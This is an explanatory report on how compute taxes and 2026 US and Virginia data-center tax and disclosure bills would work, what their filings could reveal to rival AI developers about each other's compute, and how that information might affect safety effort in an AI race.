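# Compute tax filings and what they tell rival AI developers about each other

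## Compute taxes, AI races and the question of disclosure

A compute tax is a tax based on computing power, or on a close stand-in such as the electricity a data center uses. Computing power, or "compute", is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence (AI). Like most taxes, a compute tax requires a filing, the return or report that the authorities use to work out what a taxpayer owes. These filings could record how much compute AI developers use, which developers often keep private. If rivals could read the filings, they might learn how large a competitor is and perhaps how far its work has advanced. That knowledge could make developers racing to build powerful AI either more or less careful.

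### Compute, training and running

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and the size of a training run is usually measured by its total FLOP. Chip-hours and energy are rougher measures. A developer that runs 10,000 chips for 100 days uses 24 million chip-hours. If each chip is rated at 10^15 operations a second, the run comes to about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or somewhat less in practice, since chips rarely reach their rated speed. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws one kilowatt, the run uses 24 million kilowatt-hours.

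Developers need compute both to train a model and to run it. In training, they feed the model large amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model, called inference, takes compute each time a user submits a query. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the same kinds of chip do both jobs. A developer trains a model well before anyone else can try it, and may never release it, so training compute is a clue to models that rivals have not seen. Inference compute depends heavily on how many customers the developer has, though some of it goes to unreleased models that developers run in-house to write code or do research.

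### Why governments consider taxing it

The most common argument is that if AI replaces workers on a large scale, payroll tax revenue will shrink just as more people need support. Ramzanali (2026) writes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes and $404 billion in corporate taxes for 2026.

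Opponents of a compute tax doubt that AI will erode tax revenue. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, calculates that labor's share of national income, now about 57 percent, would have to drop by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell. That share has fallen by about 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. This record is reassuring only if AI affects work the way earlier machines did, which is the point in dispute.

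A different argument for the tax is that it would make developers pay for harm they do to others. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists data-center electricity, carbon emissions, and the number of FLOPs each company uses as possible bases for one on AI. The harm might be a strained power grid. It might also be the risk of a catastrophe, since developers collect the gains from more powerful models while everybody shares the danger. Faivre and Cen include catastrophic risk among the costs that AI firms shift onto others, but they call estimates of its probability and expected harm inherently speculative, which makes the right rate hard to determine. They see a firmer case for taxes that fund regulators, and they mention the compute of the largest training runs as a possible base for those.

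Slowing AI and raising revenue are conflicting aims for a compute tax. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* explains that a tax heavy enough to slow AI down shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably slows AI little. Albrecht objects in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that data centers are capital, so the tax discourages the investment that would make AI cheaper for everyone. None of these arguments depends on what competitors might learn from the returns.

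### What the tax could measure

Lawmakers and researchers have suggested several quantities that a tax could count:

- Operations: a developer would pay for each FLOP, under what Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, call a FLOP tax.
- Chips: a data-center operator or importer would pay on the hardware when it buys it or brings it into the country.
- Electricity: a data-center operator would pay for each kilowatt-hour that the site consumes.
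- Data-center receipts: the operator would pay a percentage of what its customers pay for the use of its machines.
- Tokens: the seller of an AI service would pay on the tokens, the small pieces of text or other data, that its models process for customers.

Only a count of operations measures compute directly, and outsiders could learn little about future models from it unless it separated the compute used to train models from the compute used to run them. Faivre and Cen note that a token tax doesn't cover training at all. An electricity tax covers both training and running models, but it also covers web hosting, search and everything else that uses power in the building.

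Faivre and Cen require that any tax base be verifiable from records or reports, so the tax requires a filing. They also distinguish the taxpayer, who owes the tax, from the remitter, who files and pays it to the government. This matters for disclosure because many developers rent their compute. If the data center's owner files, the return may contain one total for a site with a dozen tenants. Irwin and colleagues would instead have the cloud company count each AI company's tokens and report the tax to the government, which would produce a figure for each developer.

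Under a flat rate, the amount of tax reveals how much electricity was used. Virginia charges data centers $0.011 per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the tax on the 100-day run imagined above would be $264,000, and a rival who learned only that sum could divide it by the rate to recover the 24 million kilowatt-hours.

### Where the debate stood in December 2026

Virginia's tax on data centers' electricity consumption is in force and runs from July 2026 to the end of June 2028 (Virginia General Assembly, *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax*, 2026). *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) calls it the first of its kind.

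Members of Congress have proposed several taxes on AI and data centers, but none has become law. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes three proposals from August 2026: a draft by Senator Ron Wyden to tax data-center operators' gross receipts, a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas to tax their electricity, and a bill by Representative Greg Casar to tax tokens. On October 23, Wyden released further plans, which also cover contributions from data centers, in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). All three lawmakers are Democrats, but Republicans have also proposed taxes. According to the Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?*, Senator Bernie Moreno's RECLAIM Act would put a 100 percent tax on state and local incentives for large AI data centers. Bragg's *Trump floats major tax on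 U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump suggested such a tax on November 20. His idea is relevant to the existing objection that domestic taxes would drive data centers abroad.

The November midterm elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress. Bills from the old Congress lapse in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Faivre and Cen stress that a tax, unlike other AI legislation, can pass the Senate with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. Trump can still veto it, however. In *2026 Midterm Elections Shift Control of Congress, Reshaping Tax Policy Outlook*, Colgren (2026) suggests that the change of control may hold back sweeping tax bills but make room for narrow, bipartisan ones.

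A compute tax in the strict sense is nowhere near enactment. None of the three August proposals is based on the number of operations, and Ramzanali's list of 34 taxes includes taxes on electricity, computer equipment, cloud computing and tokens but not on FLOPs. This is partly because economists tend to prefer taxing what people consume over what firms invest. Brookings' *Future tax policy* applies this distinction to AI by separating final AI services from productive capital, and Irwin and colleagues rate the risk to innovation as high for a FLOP tax and low for a token tax. The taxes most likely to be enacted are therefore those whose filings have the least to do with a developer's training runs.

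### Races between developers

Economists and game theorists model a race as a contest in which several developers pursue the same prize and the winner takes all or most of it. In AI, the prize might be market dominance or control of a system far more capable than any other. Each developer chooses its safety effort, meaning the precautions it takes that slow it down, such as testing longer before release or moving chips and researchers from improving a model to checking it. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety.

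A simple example shows where the pressure to cut back on safety comes from. If two developers perform equally well, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined performance, each has a 50 percent chance. If one gives up 30 percent of its performance for safety, its chance falls to about 41 percent (0.7 divided by 1.7), and its rival's rises to about 59 percent. The careful developer bears the whole loss in performance, but its rival shares the benefit of a lower risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone.

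A developer's willingness to give up the 30 percent depends partly on where it believes it stands against its rivals. A developer with a long lead could give it up and stay ahead. One that is level with a competitor may feel that it cannot, and one that is far behind may drop every precaution because it sees no other way to catch up, or leave the race. A developer that does not know its position has to pick a single level of safety effort to suit all these possibilities. Learning their true positions would make some developers more cautious and others less so, and theorists find that the overall effect depends on the kind of race.

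### Scale and progress

A developer's position in the race has two parts, scale and progress. Scale is how much compute the developer has or uses. Progress is how capable its best models are, whether or not it has released them. The gap is the difference in progress between the leader and the next developer.

Scale is evidence of progress but does not settle it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume a relation that fits many experiments with neural networks:

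p = B × X^β

Here p is performance, X is the compute that a developer spends on performance, β sets how quickly returns diminish, and B is a constant for how well the developer turns compute into performance. In practice B would reflect algorithms, data and staff skill. With β at one half, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance, and a rival whose B is twice as high needs a quarter of the compute to reach the same performance. A filing would not disclose B. It might disclose X, but more likely it would give only a total that also includes compute for customers and safety work.

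### The price effect and the information effect

A compute tax can alter an AI race in two ways. It changes the price of compute, which affects how much developers buy and how they divide it between performance and safety. Jensen and colleagues study this price effect and find that, among identical rivals, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely only if the difficulty of achieving safety rises fast enough as performance grows. The tax filings may also change what rivals know about one another. The question of disclosure concerns only this information effect.

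A compute tax's price effect and its information effect can each occur without the other. A government could set the rate at zero and still publish every return, which would leave only the information effect. It could also collect a steep tax through electricity bills and keep the records secret, so that developers would pay the tax but learn nothing about each other from it.

No published work appears to treat compute tax filings as disclosure between rivals in an AI race. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel discuss taxation in such a race, but focus on incentives such as a credit for safety research. Any account of how the filings affect rivals is therefore an inference from separate literatures on taxes and on races.

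### What developers know about each other

Race models usually compare three information conditions. In the first, no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own, which might describe an early field where no one can tell which approach will work. Under private information, each developer knows only its own capability. Under public information, every developer knows everyone's capability and knows that the others know it too.

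A developer already knows how much compute it uses, so it would learn nothing from its own tax filing. But publishing the filing could move a race part of the way from private information toward public information. The move would be only partial, for two reasons that the models leave out. Real rivals already have estimates of each other, so a published figure would only refine those estimates. The figure also measures scale, whereas the models assume that developers see capability itself.

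When a government publishes a compute tax return, each company knows that all the others can read it, and a laggard can no longer hope that the leader overestimates its compute. A leak to one rival would give that rival the figure without creating this shared knowledge.

Under confidential reporting, a government body receives the figures but may not share any single firm's figures with rivals or the public. If the secrecy holds, the developers still have private information, meaning each knows its own figures but not its rivals'.

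## Bill texts: what a filing would contain

Five texts from 2026 show what governments might ask data-center operators and AI companies to report. Four are the Virginia electricity tax and the proposals from Salinas, Wyden and Casar. The fifth, a bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, would require online publication of detailed figures for every large data center. Rivals would learn more from it than from any of the others, though it is a disclosure rule and not a compute tax.

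### Electricity: the Virginia tax and the Salinas bill

Virginia's tax has working collection rules, which leave most of the reporting to electric utilities. The text that the Virginia General Assembly passed defines a "data center operator" as anyone who "owns, operates, or occupies" a data center in the state, so one building can have several operators. The operator that pays the electric utility account owes the tax. An AI developer that leases a whole building and pays the power bill therefore owes the tax. If the landlord pays the bill, the landlord owes the tax, even if a single developer uses every machine inside. The law firm Williams Mullen, in *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026), advises owners and customers to work out which of them pays the account and whether their contracts allocate the tax properly.

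The utility adds the tax to the operator's bill as a separate line and passes the money to the State Corporation Commission, the state agency that collects it. The procedure comes from an older tax, the Code of Virginia's *Electric Utility Consumption Tax*. Under that tax's rules, the company that bills customers hands over each month what they paid the month before, and the Commission may audit the company's books. An operator that buys all its power from the grid files no return of its own.

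An operator that generates its own power sends the Commission a monthly return and payment, due by the end of the following month. It also reports its usage every quarter to the Department of Environmental Quality, which verifies the figures with the Commission. These returns and reports are the only documents under the Virginia tax in which an operator states its own consumption.

Virginia keeps at most $600 million a year from the tax, the amount that about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours would raise at 1.1 cents each. Lawmakers expected to collect $1.2 billion over two years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026), so the forecast matches the cap. The Commission refunds anything above the cap, minus its own costs, in proportion to what each operator paid. A utility could pay one monthly sum for all its customers, but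 the refunds depend on what each operator paid, so the utility or the Commission presumably has to record those amounts.

The refunds also make it harder to calculate an operator's electricity use from its tax payments. Suppose the state collects $660 million in a year and has no administrative costs. An operator that paid $66 million gets $6 million back. A rival who saw only the net payment of $60 million and divided it by the tax rate would underestimate the operator's electricity use by about 9 percent.

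Neither the budget text nor the older chapter requires anyone to publish an operator's figures. Whether a rival could get them anyway depends on tax secrecy law. The Commission has disclosed a statewide total, but it was a poor guide to consumption. Scott (2026), in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*, reports that the state collected about $26 million for power used in July and August, when the tax should have generated about $100 million. Dividing the receipts by the rate would have given 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours for Virginia's data centers in those two months, instead of roughly 9 billion. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since utilities hand over the tax only after customers pay it.

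H.R. 10102, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, would create a similar tax nationwide, but it includes almost none of this administrative detail. It would impose a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour "on each data center" with a capacity or peak load above one megawatt. Most of the bill divides the revenue among five public funds. The text doesn't specify whether the owner, the operator or the tenant owes the tax, who measures the electricity, how often a return is due, or whether anyone publishes the results. If Congress passed it as written, the Treasury would have to settle these questions.

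According to a press release from Representative Salinas, carried by Capitol Releases, the tax covers electricity generated on-site as well as power from the grid. Utility bills would therefore likely not be enough to assess it, and some operators would probably have to report their own generation, as in Virginia. The threshold is low. A site that draws one megawatt all year uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours and would owe $87,600, while the 10,000-chip training run imagined earlier would draw ten megawatts. Leddy reports that Salinas projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours.

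### Receipts: the Wyden proposal

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* is a white paper, not a bill. The staff took comments until August 31, 2026, and planned to release draft legislative language in the fall. The proposal would tax operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate". The operator is generally the party that runs and maintains the data center and can sell its services. If the operator is not the legal owner, only the operator would owe the tax.

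Receipts are a weak measure of compute because they also depend on prices. A developer that runs its own data center for its own models may have no receipts from it. To stop such companies from escaping the tax, the staff would assign them a minimum figure, called deemed minimum gross receipts. This figure is a portion of the cost of the buildings and equipment, plus yearly expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, plus a profit markup. The company would pay tax on this figure or its actual receipts, whichever is greater.

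The staff have not chosen the percentages, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a data center cost $10 billion, and the formula counts 20 percent of that each year, or $2 billion. Rent, wages and electricity add $500 million, and a 10 percent markup on the total brings the deemed minimum to $2.75 billion. If outside customers paid the operator only $1 billion, it would still owe tax on $2.75 billion. At a rate of 3 percent, the tax would be $82.5 million.

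A rival would learn more from the inputs to this calculation than from the tax itself, because spending on equipment and electricity tracks the size of a site more closely than sales do. The staff do not describe the tax return, but a tax authority could hardly check the minimum without seeing those inputs.

The staff would exempt the share of a data center's assets that dates from before 2024, so an operator with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20 percent less. To claim the reduction, an operator would have to show how much equipment it had added since the end of 2023. The largest companies, whose growth rivals would most like to know about, would not qualify.

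Two suggested size tests would determine where the deemed minimum applies. An operator whose data-center assets originally cost more than $25 billion would be subject to it at every data center it owns, leases or operates. If a customer spends at least $2 billion a year on data-center services, the minimum would also apply at any data center where that customer uses more than half of the services. The staff would extend the rules to large companies that finance or guarantee a data center in ways that amount to control, even if they do not own it.

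The customer test could link a developer to a site by name. Applying it requires knowing which customer uses more than half of a data center and how much that customer spends on data centers in total. The operator knows how much it sells to each customer but not what the customer pays other operators, so the customer or the tax authority would have to supply the total. This is an inference from how the test works, since the white paper does not cover reporting duties or publication. The staff also leave open how to treat data centers abroad that serve the US market, so a developer's foreign sites might not appear in any return.

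### Tokens: the Casar bill

H.R. 10044, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), would tax AI companies directly. Representative Greg Casar introduced it on August 6, and it went to the committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. A summary, PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, describes an annual tax on companies that develop, sell access to, or modify large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Each company would calculate two amounts and pay the larger:

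- A token-based amount, which starts at 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens that the company processes.
- A transaction-based amount, which starts at 3 percent of what the company earns from AI services, plus the value of certain dealings with related companies.

These rates would apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent and would go up as it rises, as *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reports. In an interview that TaxProf Blog excerpts, a backer of the bill says the double calculation should stop companies from gaming the tax by redefining a token. Casar argues in The American Prospect that AI companies already track usage to work out what to charge their largest customers. The records would therefore cost little to produce.

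A company cannot tell which amount is larger without calculating both, so its return would probably contain both. PolicyRisk's summary does not list the contents of the return or mention publishing it. The Treasury would write the rules with the Departments of Commerce and Labor.

The payment alone would be ambiguous. A company that paid $240 million might have processed tokens worth $12 billion, or it might have earned $8 billion from AI services and related transactions. Even the exact value of the tokens would not show how many there were, since providers charge more for tokens from some models than from others. To estimate the company's total compute, a rival would also need to know how much compute each token took.

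How much a filing would disclose depends heavily on which tokens the bill taxes, and descriptions of the bill differ on this. PolicyRisk refers to the tokens a company processes, whereas the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to the tokens companies sell. If the tax covers every token processed, a developer might have to report the work its unreleased models do in-house and put a market value on something it does not sell. A rival could get some idea from that figure of how heavily the developer relies on those models. If only sold tokens count, the return would mostly reflect the size of the customer business. PolicyRisk also mentions exclusions for some research uses, which could remove some in-house work from the total on either reading. The token count would exclude training in both cases.

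A different rule applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Casar's office, the company that deploys such a model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. The returns would come from many users, and none would show how much compute the developer has.

### Public reports: the Warner bill

S. 5054, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), would end bonus depreciation for AI data centers and separately require disclosures. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment at once instead of over several years. Ending it would make data centers more expensive, but the bill would not tax companies per kilowatt-hour or per operation, and the disclosures would not be used to calculate anyone's tax.

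For the tax change, a site counts as an AI data center if it contains at least one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI work, and if at least 20 percent of it serves to develop or operate AI. The disclosure rules are broader. They apply to data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not they run AI. By December 31 of each year, the operator would have to report on each site for the previous calendar year, including:

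- The electricity that the site contracted for or consumed in each month, and its peak demand during the year.
- Its average power usage effectiveness, which is the site's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment.
- The share of its electricity that comes from each type of on-site generation.
- The length and quantity of its long-term power contracts.
- Its monthly water use, backup power and emissions.

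Power usage effectiveness would let a rival subtract the energy used for cooling and other overhead. A site that draws 120 megawatts with a ratio of 1.2 delivers 100 megawatts to its machines, and a rival could estimate the computation from that figure. The power contracts might reveal plans, since an operator that has contracted for far more electricity than a site uses probably intends to expand it.

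An annual filing due on December 31, 2028, would cover 2027, so its figure for January 2027 could be 23 months old when the operator filed it. Rivals might learn more from the initial disclosures. At least 180 days before a new data center opens, its operator would have to submit estimates of the same quantities for the first year of operation. But the bill requires the agencies to publish the disclosures in an annual report, so an estimate could reach the public after the site had opened.

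Operators would send their reports to the state if it has chosen to collect them, and otherwise to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. States would send the two agencies a yearly compilation, and both agencies would have to post the disclosures and reports on their websites. Nondisclosure agreements could not block a required disclosure to the agencies. Penalties would be up to $50,000 a day for negligently failing to report, and up to $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to report or filing false figures. The agencies could also request information from utilities, which would let them check what operators submit.

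The largest gap is for national security. Data centers that serve only the federal government are exempt. The director of the White House budget office would decide how much data centers serving both the government and private customers must report, with possible exemptions for national security. Because AI developers and cloud companies sell to federal agencies, this provision could cover some of the sites that rivals most want to see. The bill also doesn't require data centers to report their tenants or what their machines are doing.

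### Why it matters who files

The figures in the Virginia, Wyden and Warner texts describe a data center or its operator, but a rival wants to know about a developer. An operator's return reveals a developer's compute only when the developer owns the site or is its main tenant.

If a data center uses 100 million kilowatt-hours in a month and one developer occupies all of it, that total is the developer's consumption at the site. If a rival knows only that the developer uses more than half, the developer's consumption could be anywhere between 50 and 100 million kilowatt-hours. If the developer is one of a dozen tenants, the total is only an upper limit on its consumption. A developer that rents from several cloud companies would be even harder to track, because a rival would have to find every site and estimate the developer's share of each.

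Some operators compete with their own tenants. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff mention a data-center owner that runs its own business on its machines and also leases computing power to a direct competitor. A single return would combine the compute of both. The landlord presumably knows how much its tenant uses, since it sends the bills, but the tenant may know little about the landlord's use. If the two companies share the site and the tenant accounts for 40 of the 100 million kilowatt-hours, the tenant could subtract its own use from a published total and learn that the landlord used 60 million. Publication could therefore reveal more to a tenant than to rivals elsewhere.

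Another option is to have the buyer report. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) is not a compute tax either, since it would take half of the shares of large AI companies. But it would also require businesses to file a return when their yearly purchases of AI data centers, AI computing hardware, AI services or advanced robotics exceed a threshold in existing tax law. The return would state the amount and name the seller. A developer that bought its own chips would report the spending under its own name, wherever it installed them. However, the definitions do not mention rented computing time. A developer that rents everything might therefore have no hardware purchases to report, and its cloud company would file the return instead.

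The table compares the reporting rules. "Not specified" means that the text contains no rule or, for H.R. 10044, that the published descriptions of the bill contain none.

| Text | Who reports | What they report | How often and to whom | Published for each site or company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia tax (in force) | Utility for grid power; operator for self-supplied power | Tax collected; electricity use for self-supplied power | Monthly to the State Corporation Commission; self-supplied power also quarterly to the Department of Environmental Quality | No requirement |
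| H.R. 10102 (Salinas) | Not specified | Kilowatt-hours, by implication | Not specified | Not specified |
| White paper (Wyden) | Operator, by implication | Gross receipts; for the largest companies, probably also asset costs, rent, wages and electricity | Yearly calculation; return not specified | Not specified |
| H.R. 10044 (Casar) | AI company, or the deployer of an open-weight model | Value of tokens and AI revenue, by implication | Yearly tax; return not specified | Not specified |
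| S. 5054 (Warner; not a compute tax) | Operator of each site of 25 megawatts or more | Monthly electricity, peak demand, power usage effectiveness, power contracts | Yearly, and 180 days before opening, to the state or to two federal agencies | Yes, for each site |
| S. 4825 (Sanders; not a compute tax) | Buyer | Amount of AI purchases and name of seller | For each tax year, to the Treasury | Not specified |

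## Estimates: how much a filing would add to what rivals know

A rival who saw a data center's electricity figure would have to convert it into computing operations, work out how much of the total belonged to one developer, and guess how much of that went into better models. Each step adds error. Rivals already have rough estimates from satellite images, building permits and company accounts, so a filing helps them only to the extent that it improves on those estimates.

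### From a tax base to FLOP

For an electricity tax, the conversion is:

FLOP = (site energy ÷ power usage effectiveness) × operations per joule × utilization

The division removes the energy that goes to cooling and other overhead. Operations per joule is a chip's peak speed divided by the power it draws, including its share of the power used by the server and network. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chip achieves in practice.

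Suppose a site uses 259 million kilowatt-hours in 90 days, with a power usage effectiveness of 1.2. Its machines receive 216 million kilowatt-hours, an average of 100 megawatts. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site runs about 71,000 chips. At 10^15 operations a second per chip and 35 percent utilization, they perform about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP over the 90 days.

Those inputs roughly describe the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, doing 16-bit arithmetic. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has figures for the chips that developers were using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI believes that most of the leading developers' training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which double the H100's speed. With 8-bit arithmetic, the same electricity yields 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s, 4.1 × 10^26 on Amazon's Trainium2 chips and 6.5 × 10^26 on Nvidia's newer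 GB200s.

Cooling and utilization add to the uncertainty. Google's data centers averaged a power usage effectiveness of 1.09 in 2025, while Epoch AI assumes 1.4 at peak for operators outside the largest cloud companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent utilization in the main phase of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. It assumes lower utilization for reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model practices tasks.

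A rival who didn't know the utilization, type of chip or cooling figure could take the 259 million kilowatt-hours to mean anything from 1.4 × 10^26 to 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a fivefold range. Utilization contributes a factor of 2.3, the type of chip 1.8, and cooling 1.3. Of the three, the Warner bill would disclose only the cooling figure.

A rival can convert receipts into chip-hours by dividing them by the rental price of a chip-hour. Epoch AI tried this on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and compared the result with an independent estimate based on the electrical power that OpenAI had disclosed. The spending method gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match the fleet's peak 8-bit speed) at the end of the year, and the power method gave 1.74 million. The two estimates were close, although the spending estimate had the wider margin of error.

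The dollar value of a company's tokens gives rivals only a rough idea of how much compute it used. Processing a token takes roughly two FLOP for each parameter, or internal number, that the model uses on it. Suppose a company reports tokens worth $12 billion and the average price is $5 per million tokens. It processed 2.4 × 10^15 tokens, and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. But a rival might know only that the average price was between $2 and $10 and that the model used between 30 and 300 billion parameters per token. The total could then be anywhere from 7 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, a fiftyfold range.

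### From compute to capability

An exact FLOP count would still be weak evidence of progress, because developers use most of their compute for things other than training the models they release. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024 a larger share went to R&D. Anthropic seems to have leaned further toward research. Epoch AI cites press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which would be about 60 percent of its reported $6.8 billion in cloud spending. Two developers with identical totals could therefore differ noticeably in how much compute they put into new models.

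Final training runs account for a small share of R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about 10 percent of its R&D compute budget in 2024 on the final runs of models it released. For two smaller Chinese developers, they find 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. If OpenAI's ratio still held in 2025, only about 5 percent of its total compute spending went to final runs that year. The rest of the R&D money paid for experiments, synthetic training data and trial models, which developers use to find better methods. None of the 2026 texts clearly requires a filing to separate compute used for research from compute used to serve customers.

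Better methods can also make up for less compute. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, yet GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch AI treats this as an exception, since OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation. Still, a rival who used training compute to rank the two models by capability would have put them in the wrong order.

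Developers that follow the leaders can save compute by copying them. Denain and Wu describe how a laggard may learn from publications and rumors, or train on the output of a stronger model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for this purpose. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, about 23 times the $216 million that Z.ai spent in the year to mid-2025. Yet in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Z.ai's best model was only six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity skills. Z.ai has probably raised its spending since 2025, and cybersecurity is only one measure, but the gap in capability was much smaller than one would expect from the gap in compute.

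Unreleased models weaken the link further. Denain and Wu match each period's spending with the models that came out a quarter later, to allow for the time between training and release. A site's electricity use rises when new chips are switched on, whether they are used to train an unreleased model or to answer customers' questions, so a rival could not tell from the total that the unreleased model existed.

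Filings would often name the owner of the machines rather than the developer renting them. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin. Most returns for the machines Anthropic uses would carry another company's name.

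This is less of an obstacle where the tenant is publicly known. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held chips worth about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and many press reports say it was built for Anthropic. That is about 40 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate of Anthropic's compute, so Amazon's electricity return for the campus would reveal a large part of Anthropic's compute.

### What rivals can already see

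Anyone can look up Epoch AI's estimates for the five American developers it believes have the most compute. The last column shows the top of each range divided by the bottom.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
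| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.3 |

OpenAI's row comes closest to showing what an electricity filing would achieve, because OpenAI has published its total power, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Even so, the top of the range is 1.7 times the bottom. Epoch AI had to allow for rounding, for the chance that the figures included cooling, and for uncertainty about which chips OpenAI had and how much power their servers drew. A tax return with clear definitions would remove the doubts about rounding and cooling but not those about the chips.

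For individual sites, the main evidence is satellite imagery. AI data centers produce so much heat that most have cooling units on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI counts the units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and calculates from that how much power the machines inside draw. It then infers which chips they contain from what the owner was buying at the time. Local permits also help, since operators in the United States usually need an air-quality permit for their backup generators, and the application often lists the number and size of the generators and the buildings planned.

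Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, so if it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure should usually be between 71 and 140. Six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building for the site OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. The method can also fail badly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

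The larger gaps are in coverage and in who uses the machines. Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026, its database covered 46 percent of the world's working AI compute (range: 30 to 79 percent). Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses a data center or what share each user has, because cloud companies and developers keep many of their contracts secret. Rivals with money can learn more. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis sells a data-center model to companies for business intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

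Securities filings have recently become a better source on Anthropic than any satellite imagery. On October 26, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a public share offering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the filing puts compute and infrastructure costs at $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. According to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), the filing also shows that Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure, and it names the main suppliers. A tax return would reveal little about these commitments.

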